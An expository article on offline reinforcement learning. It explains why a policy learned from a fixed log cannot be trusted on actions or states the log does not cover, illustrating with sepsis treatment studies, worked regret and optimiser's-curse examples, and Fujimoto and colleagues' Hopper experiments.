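# Offline Learning Without Exploration: What a Policy Can and Cannot Be Trusted to Do Beyond Its Data

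## Learning to act from a fixed record

Offline reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act from a fixed record of past decisions and their results, without trying any action itself. Reinforcement learning deals with problems where one decision affects the next and the benefit may come late, such as treating a patient over several days or playing chess. Most of its methods work by trial and error, in which the program acts, receives a score for what follows, and adjusts. In the offline form, people or other machines have already carried out the trials, and the program must use only the record to produce a rule for acting that does well when put to use.

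### A case from the hospital ward

Patients in septic shock have dangerously low blood pressure because of an infection. Doctors first raise it with norepinephrine and sometimes add a second drug, vasopressin. Trials offer little guidance on when to add it. In *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to derive a rule for the timing from the electronic records of 3,608 patients at five California hospitals.

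The researchers cut each hospital stay into one-hour steps, starting an hour after the onset of shock and running for at most 120 hours. The state at each step is a set of 14 measurements describing the patient, including vital signs, laboratory results and organ support. The action is whether to start vasopressin. The reward is a number that scores the step, and they computed it from death in hospital, blood lactate, blood pressure, an organ failure score and the norepinephrine dose. *ABC'S of AI* (Murray, Bauer and colleagues, 2026), a guide that teaches clinicians to read such studies critically, gives two of the values: −20 for a death and +1 for a reduction in the norepinephrine dose.

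A policy is a rule that gives, for each state, the action to take or the probability of each action. The doctors in these hospitals had a policy too, although nobody had written it down. Theirs is the behaviour policy, which is the name for the policy, human or machine, that produced the data. A trajectory is one stay from its first hour to its last. The log is all the recorded steps, each with its state, action, reward and next state.

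The learner looks for a policy with a high return, which is the sum of the rewards along a trajectory. Usually later rewards count for less:

G = r₁ + γ r₂ + γ² r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the next reward, r₂ is the one after it, and γ (gamma) is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. Kalimouttou and colleagues set γ to 0.99, so over 120 hourly steps the weight on a reward falls to about 0.30. A penalty of −20 at the end of the fifth day therefore counts as about −6 in the first hour, and six or seven early rewards of +1 would cancel it. Murray and colleagues raise a similar concern, that small repeated rewards may add up and outweigh the penalty for death.

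The length of a step matters as much as γ does. In *Optimization of glucocorticoid administration in patients with sepsis using reinforcement learning*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) studied steroid doses with the same γ of 0.99 but with day-long steps, so an outcome a week away keeps more than nine tenths of its weight. The basic reward is +1 for survival and −1 for death, the state has 17 features, and the actions are dose levels in 50 mg increments. The researchers choose all of these, and a policy with a high return is good for patients only as far as those choices are sensible.

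### The Markov decision process

The standard formal model for such problems is the Markov decision process. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, define it as a tuple (S, A, T, d₀, r, γ):

- S is the set of states and A the set of actions.
- T(s′ | s, a) is the probability that state s′ follows when the agent takes action a in state s.
- d₀ is the probability distribution of the first state.
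- r(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in state s.
- γ is the discount factor.

"Markov" means that the next state is assumed to depend only on the present state and action. On a ward this is an approximation. Murray and colleagues point out that 14 current measurements leave out trends and earlier treatment, so two patients who need different care may have the same state in the model, which is called state aliasing.

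A policy π assigns to each action a probability π(a | s). Acting on π from the first state to the last, at step H, produces a trajectory τ with probability

p(τ) = d₀(s₀) × the product, over all steps t, of π(aₜ | sₜ) T(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ)

and the quantity to maximise is the expected return over such trajectories:

J(π) = E[ r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + … ]

The learner has only samples of T, and only for the states and actions that came up under the behaviour policy. The expectation in J(π) is over the trajectories that π would produce, but the logged trajectories come from the behaviour policy.

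### Q-learning and bootstrapping

Many methods do not search for a policy directly. They first estimate how good each action is. The value function Q^π(s, a) is the expected return after taking action a in state s and following policy π from then on. If the learner had the correct values for the best possible policy, written Q∗, it could act optimally by picking the action with the highest value in every state. These optimal values satisfy an equation that links each state to the next:

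Q∗(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[ maxₐ′ Q∗(s′, a′) ]

Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, turns the equation into a procedure. The learner starts with arbitrary estimates Q(s, a). For each recorded step it computes a target:

r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′)

In this expression r is the reward that followed action a in state s, and s′ is the state that came next. The symbol a′ stands for any action available in s′, and the max picks out the highest of the current estimates for those actions. The discount factor γ scales it down because it concerns rewards one step further away. The learner then moves its old estimate part of the way towards the target:

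Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

where α, the step size, is a number between 0 and 1.

In an invented example from the ward, the current estimate for waiting another hour is −5. In one logged step, the doctor waited and the norepinephrine dose came down, for a reward of +1. In the next state, the current estimates are −4 for starting vasopressin and −6 for waiting again. The target is 1 + 0.99 × (−4) = −2.96. With α = 0.1, the estimate for waiting moves from −5 to about −4.8. The learner repeats this update over the whole log many times.

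The −4 in the example is another of the learner's estimates, not a measurement, and it may be wrong. In the standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning*, Sutton and Barto (2018) use the term *bootstrapping* for updating estimates from other estimates. Monte Carlo methods instead wait until a trajectory ends and average the returns that actually followed. Bootstrapping lets the learner use every step, and it carries information about late outcomes back from state to state, even between the trajectories of different patients that pass through the same state. But an error in one estimate can spread to all the estimates that depend on it.

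A table of values works when there are few states. With 14 continuous measurements there are far too many, so researchers usually replace the table with a neural network and train it to reduce the squared difference between Q(s, a) and the target. The network outputs a value for every combination of state and action, including those that never occur in the log. The error in the values for these unseen combinations is called extrapolation error, and the max in the target can select those values.

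Sutton and Barto state that in the tabular case, with suitable step sizes, Q-learning's estimates converge to the optimal values if the learner keeps updating all pairs of state and action. They call this continued updating a minimal requirement because any method that guarantees optimal behaviour in the general case needs it. A learner with access to the environment can meet the requirement by exploring, which means taking an action partly to learn what it leads to. Commonly, the learner takes the action with the highest estimate most of the time and a random one on, say, a tenth of the steps.

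### Online, off-policy and offline

In online reinforcement learning, the program collects new data while it trains. In the simplest version, it acts on its current policy, updates the policy based on what happened, and acts again.

In off-policy learning, the policy a program is learning about, called the target policy, may differ from the behaviour policy that generates the data. Q-learning is off-policy because its update uses the value of the best action in the next state, even if the program took a different one. Off-policy programs commonly store old experience in a buffer and train on it repeatedly, but most keep adding new experience as the policy changes.

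In offline learning, the program trains on a log collected once, without interacting with the environment, and the policy first acts only after training has ended. This requires little change to the algorithm. Levine and colleagues note that ordinary Q-learning becomes an offline method if the buffer is filled with the log and the number of new steps is set to zero, though they add that not all such methods work well.

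Older papers call offline reinforcement learning "batch" reinforcement learning, and another name for it is "fully off-policy" reinforcement learning. Like Levine and colleagues, *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) avoids "batch" because the word can also describe a program that takes in one batch of data, updates, and then collects another.

### Copying the log or improving on it

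A simpler way to get a policy from a log is to copy the logged behavior. Basic imitation learning treats the logged actions as correct answers and trains a model to predict them from the states, which requires no rewards. On the ward, it would produce a policy that starts vasopressin about when the average doctor did. *Learning dynamic treatment strategies for coronary heart diseases by artificial intelligence* points out that a model that mimics clinicians in this way does not account for how the patients fared.

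Offline reinforcement learning uses the rewards in the log to aim for a higher return than the log shows, so the policy must sometimes act differently from the behaviour policy. The AI Clinician, an early and much discussed medical system, is an example. According to *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, its developers trained it on the records of 17,083 intensive care patients, which they cut into four-hour blocks and sorted into 750 states. It recommended less intravenous fluid and more blood-pressure medication than the doctors had given.

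More recent policies depart from practice just as clearly. When Kalimouttou and colleagues applied their rule to the records of 10,217 patients from other hospitals, it recommended vasopressin for 87% of them, whereas doctors had given it to 31%. Even among the 2,362 patients who received the drug and would also have received it under the rule, the starting hour matched in only 14%. By contrast, the steroid policy of Zhang and colleagues would treat fewer patients than doctors did. In their external dataset, it would give steroids to about 22% of patients on the first day, compared with 47% under the doctors. Neither study treated patients on a learned policy's recommendation, so the estimates of benefit also come from records. Kalimouttou and colleagues ask for randomised trials before anyone uses their rule at the bedside.

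### Why accept the restriction

Trials would settle many of these questions, and the reasons for avoiding them vary by field. In medicine, the reasons are mostly safety and ethics. Levine and colleagues rule out treating patients with a partially trained policy, and *Preventing relapse in ulcerative colitis remission maintenance* describes randomised exploration as rarely ethical in patient care. Safety is also an obstacle in driving. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) observes that a company cannot send a possibly unsafe controller back onto the road to gather better data, so it has to work from logs of human driving.

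For robots and conversational programs, the obstacle is more often cost. A robot arm can practise, but a home robot cooking many meals in many kitchens would need a very large amount of practice for each skill. Levine and colleagues suggest reusing everything the robot has done before. In their example, a robot could perhaps learn to make a soup with onions and carrots from its records of making an onion and meat soup and a carrot and cucumber soup.

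Medicine does run trials, but each one tests only a few strategies. *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock* describes VASSPR, a trial of vasopressin timing in which whole hospitals follow one of two strategies. They either start the drug when the dose of other blood-pressure drugs reaches the equivalent of 0.1 micrograms of norepinephrine per kilogram per minute, or wait until it reaches 0.4. The investigators picked both thresholds from the range of usual practice. There are far more than two possible policies for making a new decision every hour from 14 measurements.

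Logs are plentiful. Kalimouttou et al. and Zhang et al. both used MIMIC-IV, a public database from one Boston hospital that covers more than 300,000 people and nearly 550,000 admissions. Other kinds of machine learning have improved steadily with more data, and researchers hope that policies will too.

### The argument in outline

The case against trusting an offline policy beyond its data rests on four premises.

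1. The log contains no outcomes for actions that nobody took. It shows what followed the action that the behaviour policy chose in a given state, and the results of the alternatives are missing.
2. Optimisation favours overrated actions. Where value estimates contain errors, picking the action with the highest estimate tends to pick one whose value is too high, and bootstrapping passes the excess on to other estimates.
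3. A policy's own choices lead it into unfamiliar states. Once it acts differently from the behaviour policy, it brings about situations that the log contains rarely or not at all.
4. Without new trials, none of this gets corrected. An online learner that overrates an action will try it and find out, while an offline learner has the same log at the end of training as at the beginning.

They are meant to support the conclusion that an offline learner cannot correct its errors where the log has little data, and can therefore be trusted only as far as the log's coverage allows. Coverage is how well the log represents the states and actions that the learned policy would visit.

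## What a record cannot say about actions nobody took

The first premise concerns outcomes that are missing from the log because nobody took the action. When an action has few records, chance can leave its average outcome some way from the truth, and more records bring it closer, but an action nobody took has no average to improve. Econometricians call the problem of too few records statistical imprecision and the problem of missing outcomes identification. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, describes identification problems as those that remain even when the sample grows without bound, and writes that better data can reduce them but more of the same data cannot.

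### Two worlds with the same log

In a hypothetical choice between two actions, A and C, rewards lie between 0 and 1. The log has enough records of A to establish beyond doubt that its average reward is 0.6, but nobody has ever tried C. C would be the worse action if its reward were always 0 and the better one if it were always 1. The log would be the same in both cases because it holds only records of A.

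An offline learner given the same log produces the same policy in both worlds. Suppose that policy chooses C with probability p. Its regret is the best action's average reward minus its own.

- If C pays 0, the best action earns 0.6 and the policy earns 0.6(1 − p), so the regret is 0.6p.
- If C pays 1, the best action earns 1 and the policy earns 0.6(1 − p) + p, so the regret is 0.4(1 − p).

| p | Regret if C pays 0 | Regret if C pays 1 | Worst case |
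|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 0.2 | 0.12 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| 0.4 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 0.7 | 0.42 | 0.12 | 0.42 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.60 |

The maximum regret is smallest at p = 0.4, where the two regrets are equal at 0.24, and no offline learner can guarantee less. This holds even if C's reward can be anything between 0 and 1, because the extremes produce the largest regrets. The 0.4 follows from a general rule by the economist Jörg Stoye, which *Inequality Sensitive Optimal Treatment Assignment* (2024) restates. Under that rule, maximum regret is smallest when the share of people given an untried innovation equals 1 minus the known success rate of the existing treatment. Some decision-makers cannot mix treatments, such as a hospital that must treat like patients alike. According to *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory* (2022), the lowest maximum regret they can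 achieve is the smaller of the two options' maximum regrets, which here is 0.4, from always choosing A.

More records of A leave every number in the table where it is. One trial of C settles the matter, and it costs at most 0.6, once. The mixed policy can lose an average of 0.24 at every decision, or 240 over a thousand decisions. (If C's reward varied from trial to trial, one trial would not be enough, but each would help.)

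Minimising the worst regret is only one way to choose. A decision-maker who maximises the lowest possible reward will always pick A. One who maximises expected reward will always pick C if they think it is more than 60% likely to pay 1. That probability has to come from somewhere other than the log.

One objection is that actions are usually missing for a reason. Sachdeva, Su and Joachims (2020), in *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support*, observe that a system in use is likely to avoid actions with low rewards. That would make the world where C's reward is 0 the more likely one. This is a sensible guess, but it depends on a belief about why the people or programs that produced the log avoided C. They would have left the same log if they had avoided it because of its price, out of habit, or under a rule nobody had reviewed for years.

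A model that fits the log perfectly can still be wrong about an action that the log doesn't contain. An appendix to *A Formal Treatment of Sequential Ignorability* gives a simple example. A first measurement is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and a second measurement equals the first, plus 1 if the person receives treatment. Nobody in the observed data receives treatment. A model can correctly predict that the second measurement equals the first without treatment, wrongly predict that it will be 0 with treatment, and still make no errors on the data. *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q\*-Approximation and Partial Coverage* (2026) uses a similar construction to prove a limit on all offline algorithms. Its environments differ only in the final rewards of actions that never appear in the dataset, so the data have the same distribution in each.

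Greater ability does not help a learner that has only the log. In *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, Dominitz and Manski (2025) see no indication that AI systems built on today's machine learning will outperform people at problems of this kind. Their argument about missing information is stronger than this forecast. A very capable system might know enough pharmacology to judge which world is likelier, or might reason from similar drugs, but its answer would then be only as good as the knowledge it brought from outside the log.

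### Counterfactual queries and overlap

A counterfactual query is a "what if" question about a course of action other than the one in the data. Levine and colleagues consider such queries central to offline reinforcement learning. *Budgeting Counterfactual for Offline RL* describes the learner's task as a sequence of these queries, one for each decision.

No record can show how a single patient would have fared under a treatment they did not receive. A patient who received vasopressin in the sixth hour cannot also have waited, and Dominitz and Manski point out that this is true even in a randomised trial. But a log may include other patients in the same state who did wait. Their outcomes can stand in for the missing one under two conditions, both of which have long-established names in causal inference, the study of cause and effect from data.

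Exchangeability means that the people who received a treatment and those who did not would have had the same average outcome if both groups had received the same treatment. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* gives "no confounding" as another name for it.

Positivity, or overlap, means that within every group of people who are alike in the relevant respects, each treatment has a probability above zero. Sachdeva and colleagues define a slightly weaker condition for offline policies. A behaviour policy has full support for a new policy if, in each situation, it gives some probability to every action the new policy might take. Actions the new policy never takes are irrelevant to estimating its reward, but they matter for knowing whether it is the best policy available.

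Positivity can fail by rule or by chance. Stroke guidelines rule out clot-dissolving drugs (thrombolysis) for patients who arrive more than 24 hours after the stroke. *Conducting descriptive epidemiology and causal inference studies using observational data* gives this as an example of deterministic non-positivity, in which some patients cannot receive the treatment. In random non-positivity, those patients could have received it, but none of them in the data did. *Methods in causal inference. Part 1* calls the absence of random non-positivity the only identifying assumption that data can verify.

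The two failures can look the same in a finite log. If doctors choose an action on average once in a thousand visits to some state, a log of a thousand such visits has about a 37% chance of containing no instance of it. That log would look the same as if a rule forbade the action. Someone who knows whether such a rule exists can tell the two cases apart.

A common remedy is to restrict the analysis to people who had some chance of receiving each treatment. *Toward New Directions in Human Biology* warns that this changes what is being estimated, because the result then applies only to that part of the population. Similarly, an offline learner that considers only logged actions looks for the best action somebody tried rather than the best action overall.

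Sachdeva and colleagues work out the cost of missing support for contextual bandits, which are problems with a single decision in each situation, such as which film to recommend. They define a policy's support divergence as the average probability it gives to actions that the behaviour policy never takes. They then prove that one widely used kind of learner can fall short of the best policy by at least

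(highest reward − lowest reward) × (largest support divergence among the candidate policies)

even with unlimited data. The proof uses a world in which every logged action pays the lowest reward and every unlogged action pays the highest.

These learners can also make the opposite mistake and overrate a policy that takes unlogged actions. They score a policy by reweighting the logged rewards, so an action with no records adds nothing to the score, as if its reward were 0. That is harmless when 0 is the lowest reward, but in the paper's example rewards run from −1 to 0. A good policy averages −0.1 and a bad one averages −0.7. If the bad policy takes unlogged actions 60% of the time, each with a reward of −1, its score leaves out that −0.6. Both policies then score −0.1, and the learner may choose the bad one.

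In 2020 the same researchers tested several remedies on an image-classification dataset and a credit-card fraud dataset. They simulated logs in which any action with a probability below 1% was missing. A learner restricted to logged actions improved least with more training data, probably because the best actions were often among the missing ones. Learners that filled the gaps with predicted rewards did well as long as the predictions were good, but lost much of their accuracy when the prediction model had fewer input features. The researchers preferred a third remedy, which limits how much probability a policy may put on unlogged actions.

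### Which gaps more records can fill

A log can fail to show an action's effect for four reasons: it may have no data on the action, too little data, confounded data, or data from a world that has since changed. Continued logging under the same behaviour policy reliably fixes only the second problem.

Stroke records, for example, contain no cases of thrombolysis after 24 hours, and another ten years of records will add none as long as the guideline stands and doctors follow it.

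When the behaviour policy rarely takes an action, the dataset contains few examples of it. According to *A Tutorial* (Che, 2025), the uncertainty about a state-action pair is roughly proportional to one over the square root of its count in the dataset. For a treatment that works half the time, the typical error in the estimated success rate is 0.1 after 25 uses, 0.05 after 100 and 0.01 after 2,500. Halving the error therefore takes four times as many uses. The error still shrinks when a treatment is rare, but this can be slow. If doctors choose the treatment once in a thousand visits to the state, 100 uses take about 100,000 visits.

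Data are confounded when the decision-maker acted on something that affects the outcome and is absent from the log. Suppose a very long log contains equal numbers of patients on drug X and drug Y, with 80% surviving on X and 60% on Y. The obvious reading is that X is better, and in one possible world it is. In another, half of the patients are frail. The doctors can see this at the bedside, nobody records it, and they tend to give the frail patients Y:

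| Patients | Share given X | Survival on X | Survival on Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sturdy half | 80% | 90% | 100% |
| Frail half | 20% | 40% | 50% |
| All, as in the log | 50% | 80% | 60% |

Here Y is better for both kinds of patient. Giving everyone Y would save 75% of patients, compared with 65% for X. Both drugs have plenty of records, so a lack of overlap is not the problem.

*Delphic Offline Reinforcement Learning under Nonidentifiable Hidden Confounding* (Pace, Yèche and colleagues, 2023) constructs a similar pair of worlds, with the same observed actions and rewards but different best actions. Its real-life examples are drivers who respond to road conditions and physicians who take a patient's appearance into account. The paper calls the disagreement among all the worlds that could have produced the log "delphic uncertainty" and shows that it remains even with infinite data. In the drug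 example, recording the hidden factor or assigning the drugs at random would remove it.

How much can a confounded log establish if one assumes nothing about why the doctors chose as they did? Manski worked this out in 1990 for outcomes between 0 and 1. Write y(t) for the outcome a person would have under treatment t. Its average over the whole population must satisfy

(average outcome of those who got t) × (share who got t) ≤ average of y(t) ≤ the same product + (share who did not get t)

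The lower limit is the average outcome if everyone who did not get t would have had an outcome of 0 under it, and the upper limit is the average if they would all have had an outcome of 1. Half of the patients got drug X and 80% of those survived, so the survival rate if everyone had received X lies between 0.40 and 0.90. For Y it lies between 0.30 and 0.80. The width of each interval is the share of patients who did not get the drug, and more records do not narrow it. For an action that nobody took, that share is 1, so the interval runs from 0 to 1.

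With two treatments, the widths of the intervals always add up to 1, so the intervals always overlap or at least touch. A log alone, however long, therefore cannot prove that one of two treatments is better. *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019) gives a formula for the mix of treatments with the smallest worst-case regret. Under this formula, 40% of patients get Y, with a regret of up to 0.24. These are the same figures as for the untried action C, even though there may be any number of records for both drugs.

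Assumptions can narrow the intervals. If doctors had assigned the drugs at random, the averages in a long log would be the answer. Manski also gives an example of a weaker assumption, that three clinicians' patients would all respond alike on average. The clinicians' records put a survival probability between 0.4 and 0.7, 0.2 and 0.6, and 0.5 and 1. Under this assumption, the probability must lie in all three intervals, so it is between 0.5 and 0.6. But if one clinician gets sicker patients, this narrower interval may be wrong. Stronger assumptions make the inference less credible, which Manski calls the Law of Decreasing Credibility.

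A log may also be out of date. Suppose it dates from years when an antibiotic worked well, and the bacteria have since become resistant. More records from those years would give a more precise estimate of a success rate that no longer applies. In an example from *Offline-Online Reinforcement Learning for Linear Mixture MDPs* (2026), the logged policy always takes the action that was best at the time. The log therefore covers the best policy for the old environment but has no data on the other actions, one of which is best in the new environment. The learner has to explore, and no amount of old data reduces the order of its regret.

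Records made after the change can help if somebody still takes the relevant actions and the learner knows which records are old. But the log cannot rule out a future change. Manski recalls the philosopher Nelson Goodman's puzzle that past observations alone do not show that green things will stay green rather than turn blue. Someone who expects them to stay green is assuming that their physical properties are stable.

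### The assumption of adequate data

The best-known survey of offline reinforcement learning covers untried actions in a single paragraph. Levine and colleagues call the lack of exploration arguably the most obvious challenge of the field. They write that if the dataset does not show the high-reward regions of the environment, discovering them may be impossible. Since there is "nothing that we can do" about this, they set the matter aside and assume that the dataset covers high-reward transitions well enough to make learning feasible.

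A survey of algorithms can reasonably assume that the data are adequate, because no algorithm can add an observation to a fixed log. But in the example of A and C, the log is adequate if C's reward is 0, since it then contains the best action, and inadequate if C's reward is 1. Assuming that the data are adequate therefore means assuming that C is not the better action, which is the point in dispute. Sachdeva and colleagues make the same objection to earlier work that assumed the log covers an optimal policy, and they call that assumption untestable.

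In a footnote, Levine and colleagues said that defining adequate coverage formally was an open problem, and that they knew of no non-trivial condition on a dataset that would guarantee a near-optimal policy. Theorists have since found several combinations of conditions that are sufficient. Che lists these alongside combinations that fail, and every sufficient combination includes some requirement on coverage. The more realistic requirements concern the coverage of one particular policy, and the learner then aims only to do about as well as that policy, which may not be the best one. If a policy takes actions that never appear in the log, the concentrability coefficient, the usual measure of coverage, is infinite. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* states that consistent improvement is then impossible without further assumptions.

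A log can mislead even if it contains every high-reward action many times. The log of drugs X and Y had plenty of records of both, and the antibiotic log had plenty of records of what used to be the best treatment. Good coverage prevents errors caused by missing or sparse data, but not errors caused by hidden factors or by changes after the data was collected.

An algorithm, or a researcher who receives a finished dataset, can do nothing about actions missing from the data. A hospital or company that is still collecting data can record what its staff take into account, vary some decisions at random where that is safe, or run a trial of the action nobody has taken.

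## Why a learner prefers actions it has overrated

Gaps in the log do harm mainly because the learner still considers unrecorded actions. Its value network gives an estimate for every action, recorded or not, and the learner picks the action with the highest estimate. This choice favours actions whose estimates are too high, even when the network is as likely to underestimate an action as to overestimate it.

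### The optimiser's curse

Suppose a learner must choose among 101 actions. One is known from the log to be worth 1. The other 100 are untried, and each is worth 0. The learner's estimate for each untried action is its true value plus a random error. These errors are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so on average the learner does not overrate an untried action picked at random.

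The highest of the 100 estimates nevertheless averages about 2.5. *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* gives the average of the highest of n such errors as about (0.2069 ln(ln n) + 0.942)⁴. Typically about 16 of the estimates exceed 1, and the chance that none does is less than one in ten million. The learner therefore almost always passes over the known action, expecting about 2.5 but getting 0.

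Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, gave the effect its name. They were writing about decision analysts, who rank alternatives by estimated value and recommend the highest. The gap between the estimate and the true value of the chosen option is the disappointment, and a short proof in Ben-Haim's *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (2019) shows that its average is never negative if the estimates are unbiased. Let i be the chosen option and j the one that is truly best. Then

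estimate(i) − true(i) ≥ estimate(i) − true(j) ≥ estimate(j) − true(j)

The first inequality holds because j is truly at least as good as i, and the second because i has the highest estimate. The estimate for j is unbiased, so the last expression averages 0 and the first expression averages 0 or more. The proof does not require the errors to be normal or independent.

The average disappointment grows with the number of options. When all options are equally good, it is 0.56 standard deviations with two options, 0.85 with three and 1.54 with ten. It shrinks when the true values are far apart, because the best option then usually has the highest estimate. The 2006 paper overstated how fast it shrinks, and *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) gives new figures. For three options whose true values are one standard deviation apart, the average disappointment is 0.54,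 not the 0.22 originally reported. At two standard deviations apart, it is 0.21.

Shared errors also weaken the curse. If all 100 untried actions had the same error, the highest estimate would average 0 and would beat the known action only 16% of the time. A neural network tends to make similar errors for similar actions, so a hundred variations on one action are less likely to include a large overestimate than a hundred actions with independent errors.

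In a log, however, some actions have far more records than others, and a learner that picks the highest estimate tends to favour actions with few records. Suppose 100 actions are all worth 0, and the errors in their estimates have a standard deviation of 0.1 for 50 of them and 1 for the other 50. The highest estimate averages about 0.22 in the first group and about 2.25 in the second.

A Bayesian remedy is to mix each estimate with a prior expectation. If the learner knew that the values of untried actions of this kind have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.5, it would multiply each estimate by 0.2. An estimate of 2.5 would become 0.5, and the learner would choose the known action. Smith and Winkler showed that this removes the curse, but Ben-Haim asks where the probabilities are supposed to come from.

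### How bootstrapping spreads the excess

Each Q-learning update uses a target that includes the highest estimate in the next state. If that estimate belongs to an overrated action that nobody took, part of the excess passes to the estimate for the logged action. Thousands of records of the logged action do not prevent this, because they supply only the reward and the next state, not the next state's value.

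Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, calculated how much Q-learning overestimates. They assumed n equally good actions with independent errors spread evenly between −ε and ε. The highest estimate is then too high by ε(n − 1)/(n + 1) on average, which is 0.2 for five actions and ε = 0.3. The update multiplies this error by the discount factor γ and adds it to the estimate for the previous step.

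The excess then builds up. Let b be the amount that the maximum adds each time, and let every estimate start out correct. After each round of updates,

new excess = γ × (old excess + b)

With γ = 0.99 the excess is 0.99b after one round, about 9.5b after ten and about 63b after a hundred. It stops growing when the old and new excess are equal, which happens at

γb / (1 − γ)

or 99b. With γ = 0.9 it would be only 9b.

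A stay on the ward has at most 120 steps, so the first-hour estimate can be too high by at most about 69b. If taking the maximum added 0.1 each time, that estimate would be almost 7 too high, more than enough to cancel the discounted penalty for a death at the end of the fifth day.

The calculation assumes that b stays the same. If errors grow in proportion to the estimates, the excess may never settle. An error of 2% at each round multiplies the estimates by 0.99 × 1.02, or about 1.01, so they grow without limit.

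Overestimation does harm when it is uneven, since an equal excess on every action would leave their ranking unchanged. Small differences can be enough. Thrun and Schwartz considered tasks with a reward of 1 at the goal, where neighbouring steps have nearly equal values. In their worst case, for a task of 60 steps with five actions, they expect Q-learning to fail at any discount factor γ if ε exceeds about 0.009. They also trained a simulated robot to drive around an obstacle to a goal. Even with the best of their approximation methods, learning failed completely when γ was 0.98 or more. With one of the less successful methods, values often exceeded their targets by 10 or more, although no return could be higher than 1.

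### What changes when the agent can try the action

An online agent faced with the same 101 actions would also begin with the one it overrates most. It would then go through these steps:

1. It takes the action with an estimate of 2.5 and receives a reward of 0.
2. It moves the estimate towards the reward. With a step size of 0.1, the estimate falls to 2.25.
3. It again takes whichever action now has the highest estimate, which may be a different one.
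4. After nine trials of the first action, that estimate is below 1. Once the same has happened to every other overrated action, the agent settles on the known one.

This takes the online agent about 65 trials on average, and each trial yields 1 less than the known action would. An offline learner starts with the same estimates but gets no trials. Its policy loses 1 at every decision while it is in use, so after about 65 decisions it has lost more than the online agent ever will.

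The online agent's trials may also uncover a good action. If one of the 100 actions had really been worth 3, its estimate would probably have been among the highest, and the agent would soon have found it. Some exploration methods deliberately give uncertain actions high estimates for this reason, a strategy known as optimism in the face of uncertainty. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2019), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, observe that overestimation can produce such exploration by accident when the agent collects its own data. An offline learner cannot try the actions it overestimates, so it has no way to test those estimates.

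The correction applies only to overestimates. An agent that always takes the action with the highest estimate will never try one that it wrongly rates below 1, which is one reason to take some random actions as well.

Letting a learner try its actions does not completely eliminate overestimation either. Thrun and Schwartz's robot overestimated even though it was free to practise, and *Double Q-learning for Value-based* (2025) describes overestimation as pervasive in reinforcement learning and liable to persist through training. The usual countermeasure online is double Q-learning, which keeps two sets of estimates and uses one to pick the action and the other to score it. In the example of the 100 untried actions, an independent second estimate of the chosen action would average 0, so the learner would no longer expect 2.5. But it would still have used the first set to pick an action worth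 less than the known one. Durkin, Stolte and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction*, write that double Q-learning and similar measures can only slightly reduce overestimation offline and do not solve the underlying problem.

### Extrapolation error and its causes

Extrapolation error enters an update when, in the next state, the policy being learned would choose an action that is rare or absent in the log. Fujimoto and colleagues, who introduced the term, name three causes.

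- **Absent data.** If the log has nothing close to a state-action pair, its estimate can be arbitrarily wrong.
- **Model bias.** The log contains only a sample of what can follow an action. If a drug works half the time and the log has one use of it, which succeeded, the learner will treat success as certain.
- **Training mismatch.** Training minimises the average error over the log, so common pairs count most. The network may fit them well and still be poor at the pairs that the new policy would choose. Giving those pairs more weight helps only if the log contains them.

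A learner can overrate actions missing from its data even without a neural network. Fujimoto and colleagues prove that tabular Q-learning, trained on a fixed log, converges to the optimal values of a different decision process. In that process, the transition probabilities are the frequencies in the log, and any action missing from the log ends the episode with a reward equal to its initial estimate. That estimate is arbitrary, but the learner never revises it. On the ward, where the estimates for recorded actions might be −4 and −6, an unrecorded action that started at 0 would stay at 0 and look best.

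The same paper gives an example in which the log contains only optimal behaviour. There are two states and two actions, and the only reward is 1 for taking the second action in the first state. The best policy takes that action, moves to the second state, and returns by taking the first action. The log contains one record of each step. An older method, kernel-based reinforcement learning, values an action by averaging over its logged examples, giving more weight to those from similar states. With only one example of each action, it gives each action the same value in both states. If γ is 0.99, that value is about 50.3 for the second action and 49.7 for the first. The method therefore chooses the second action in both states, even though that action earns nothing in the second state. Both values are correct for the states in which the actions were logged, and the mistake comes entirely from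 applying them to other states.

### Three experiments with a hopping robot

Fujimoto and colleagues studied this problem in Hopper-v1, a simulated one-legged robot that has to hop forward, using DDPG, a standard algorithm at the time. Because the robot's actions are continuous, DDPG cannot compare them all, so it trains a second network to output the action the value network rates highest.

In each experiment, one DDPG agent produced the data and a second, with different random initial weights, learned from the data without acting.

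| Experiment | How the first agent produced the log | Result for the second agent |
|---|---|---|
| Final buffer | It trained for 1 million steps with large random noise, N(0, 0.5), added to its actions, and the log kept every step | Poor performance and very unstable value estimates |
| Concurrent | It trained for 1 million steps with noise of N(0, 0.1), while the second agent learned from the same growing log | Worse than the first agent in every trial, with diverging value estimates |
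| Imitation | After its training had finished, it acted as an expert for 1 million steps | Failure to learn, with rapidly diverging value estimates |

The researchers ran each experiment with five random seeds. To check the value estimates, they sampled 100 state-action pairs from the log, ran the simulator from each to the end of the episode under the current policy, and compared the returns with the estimates.

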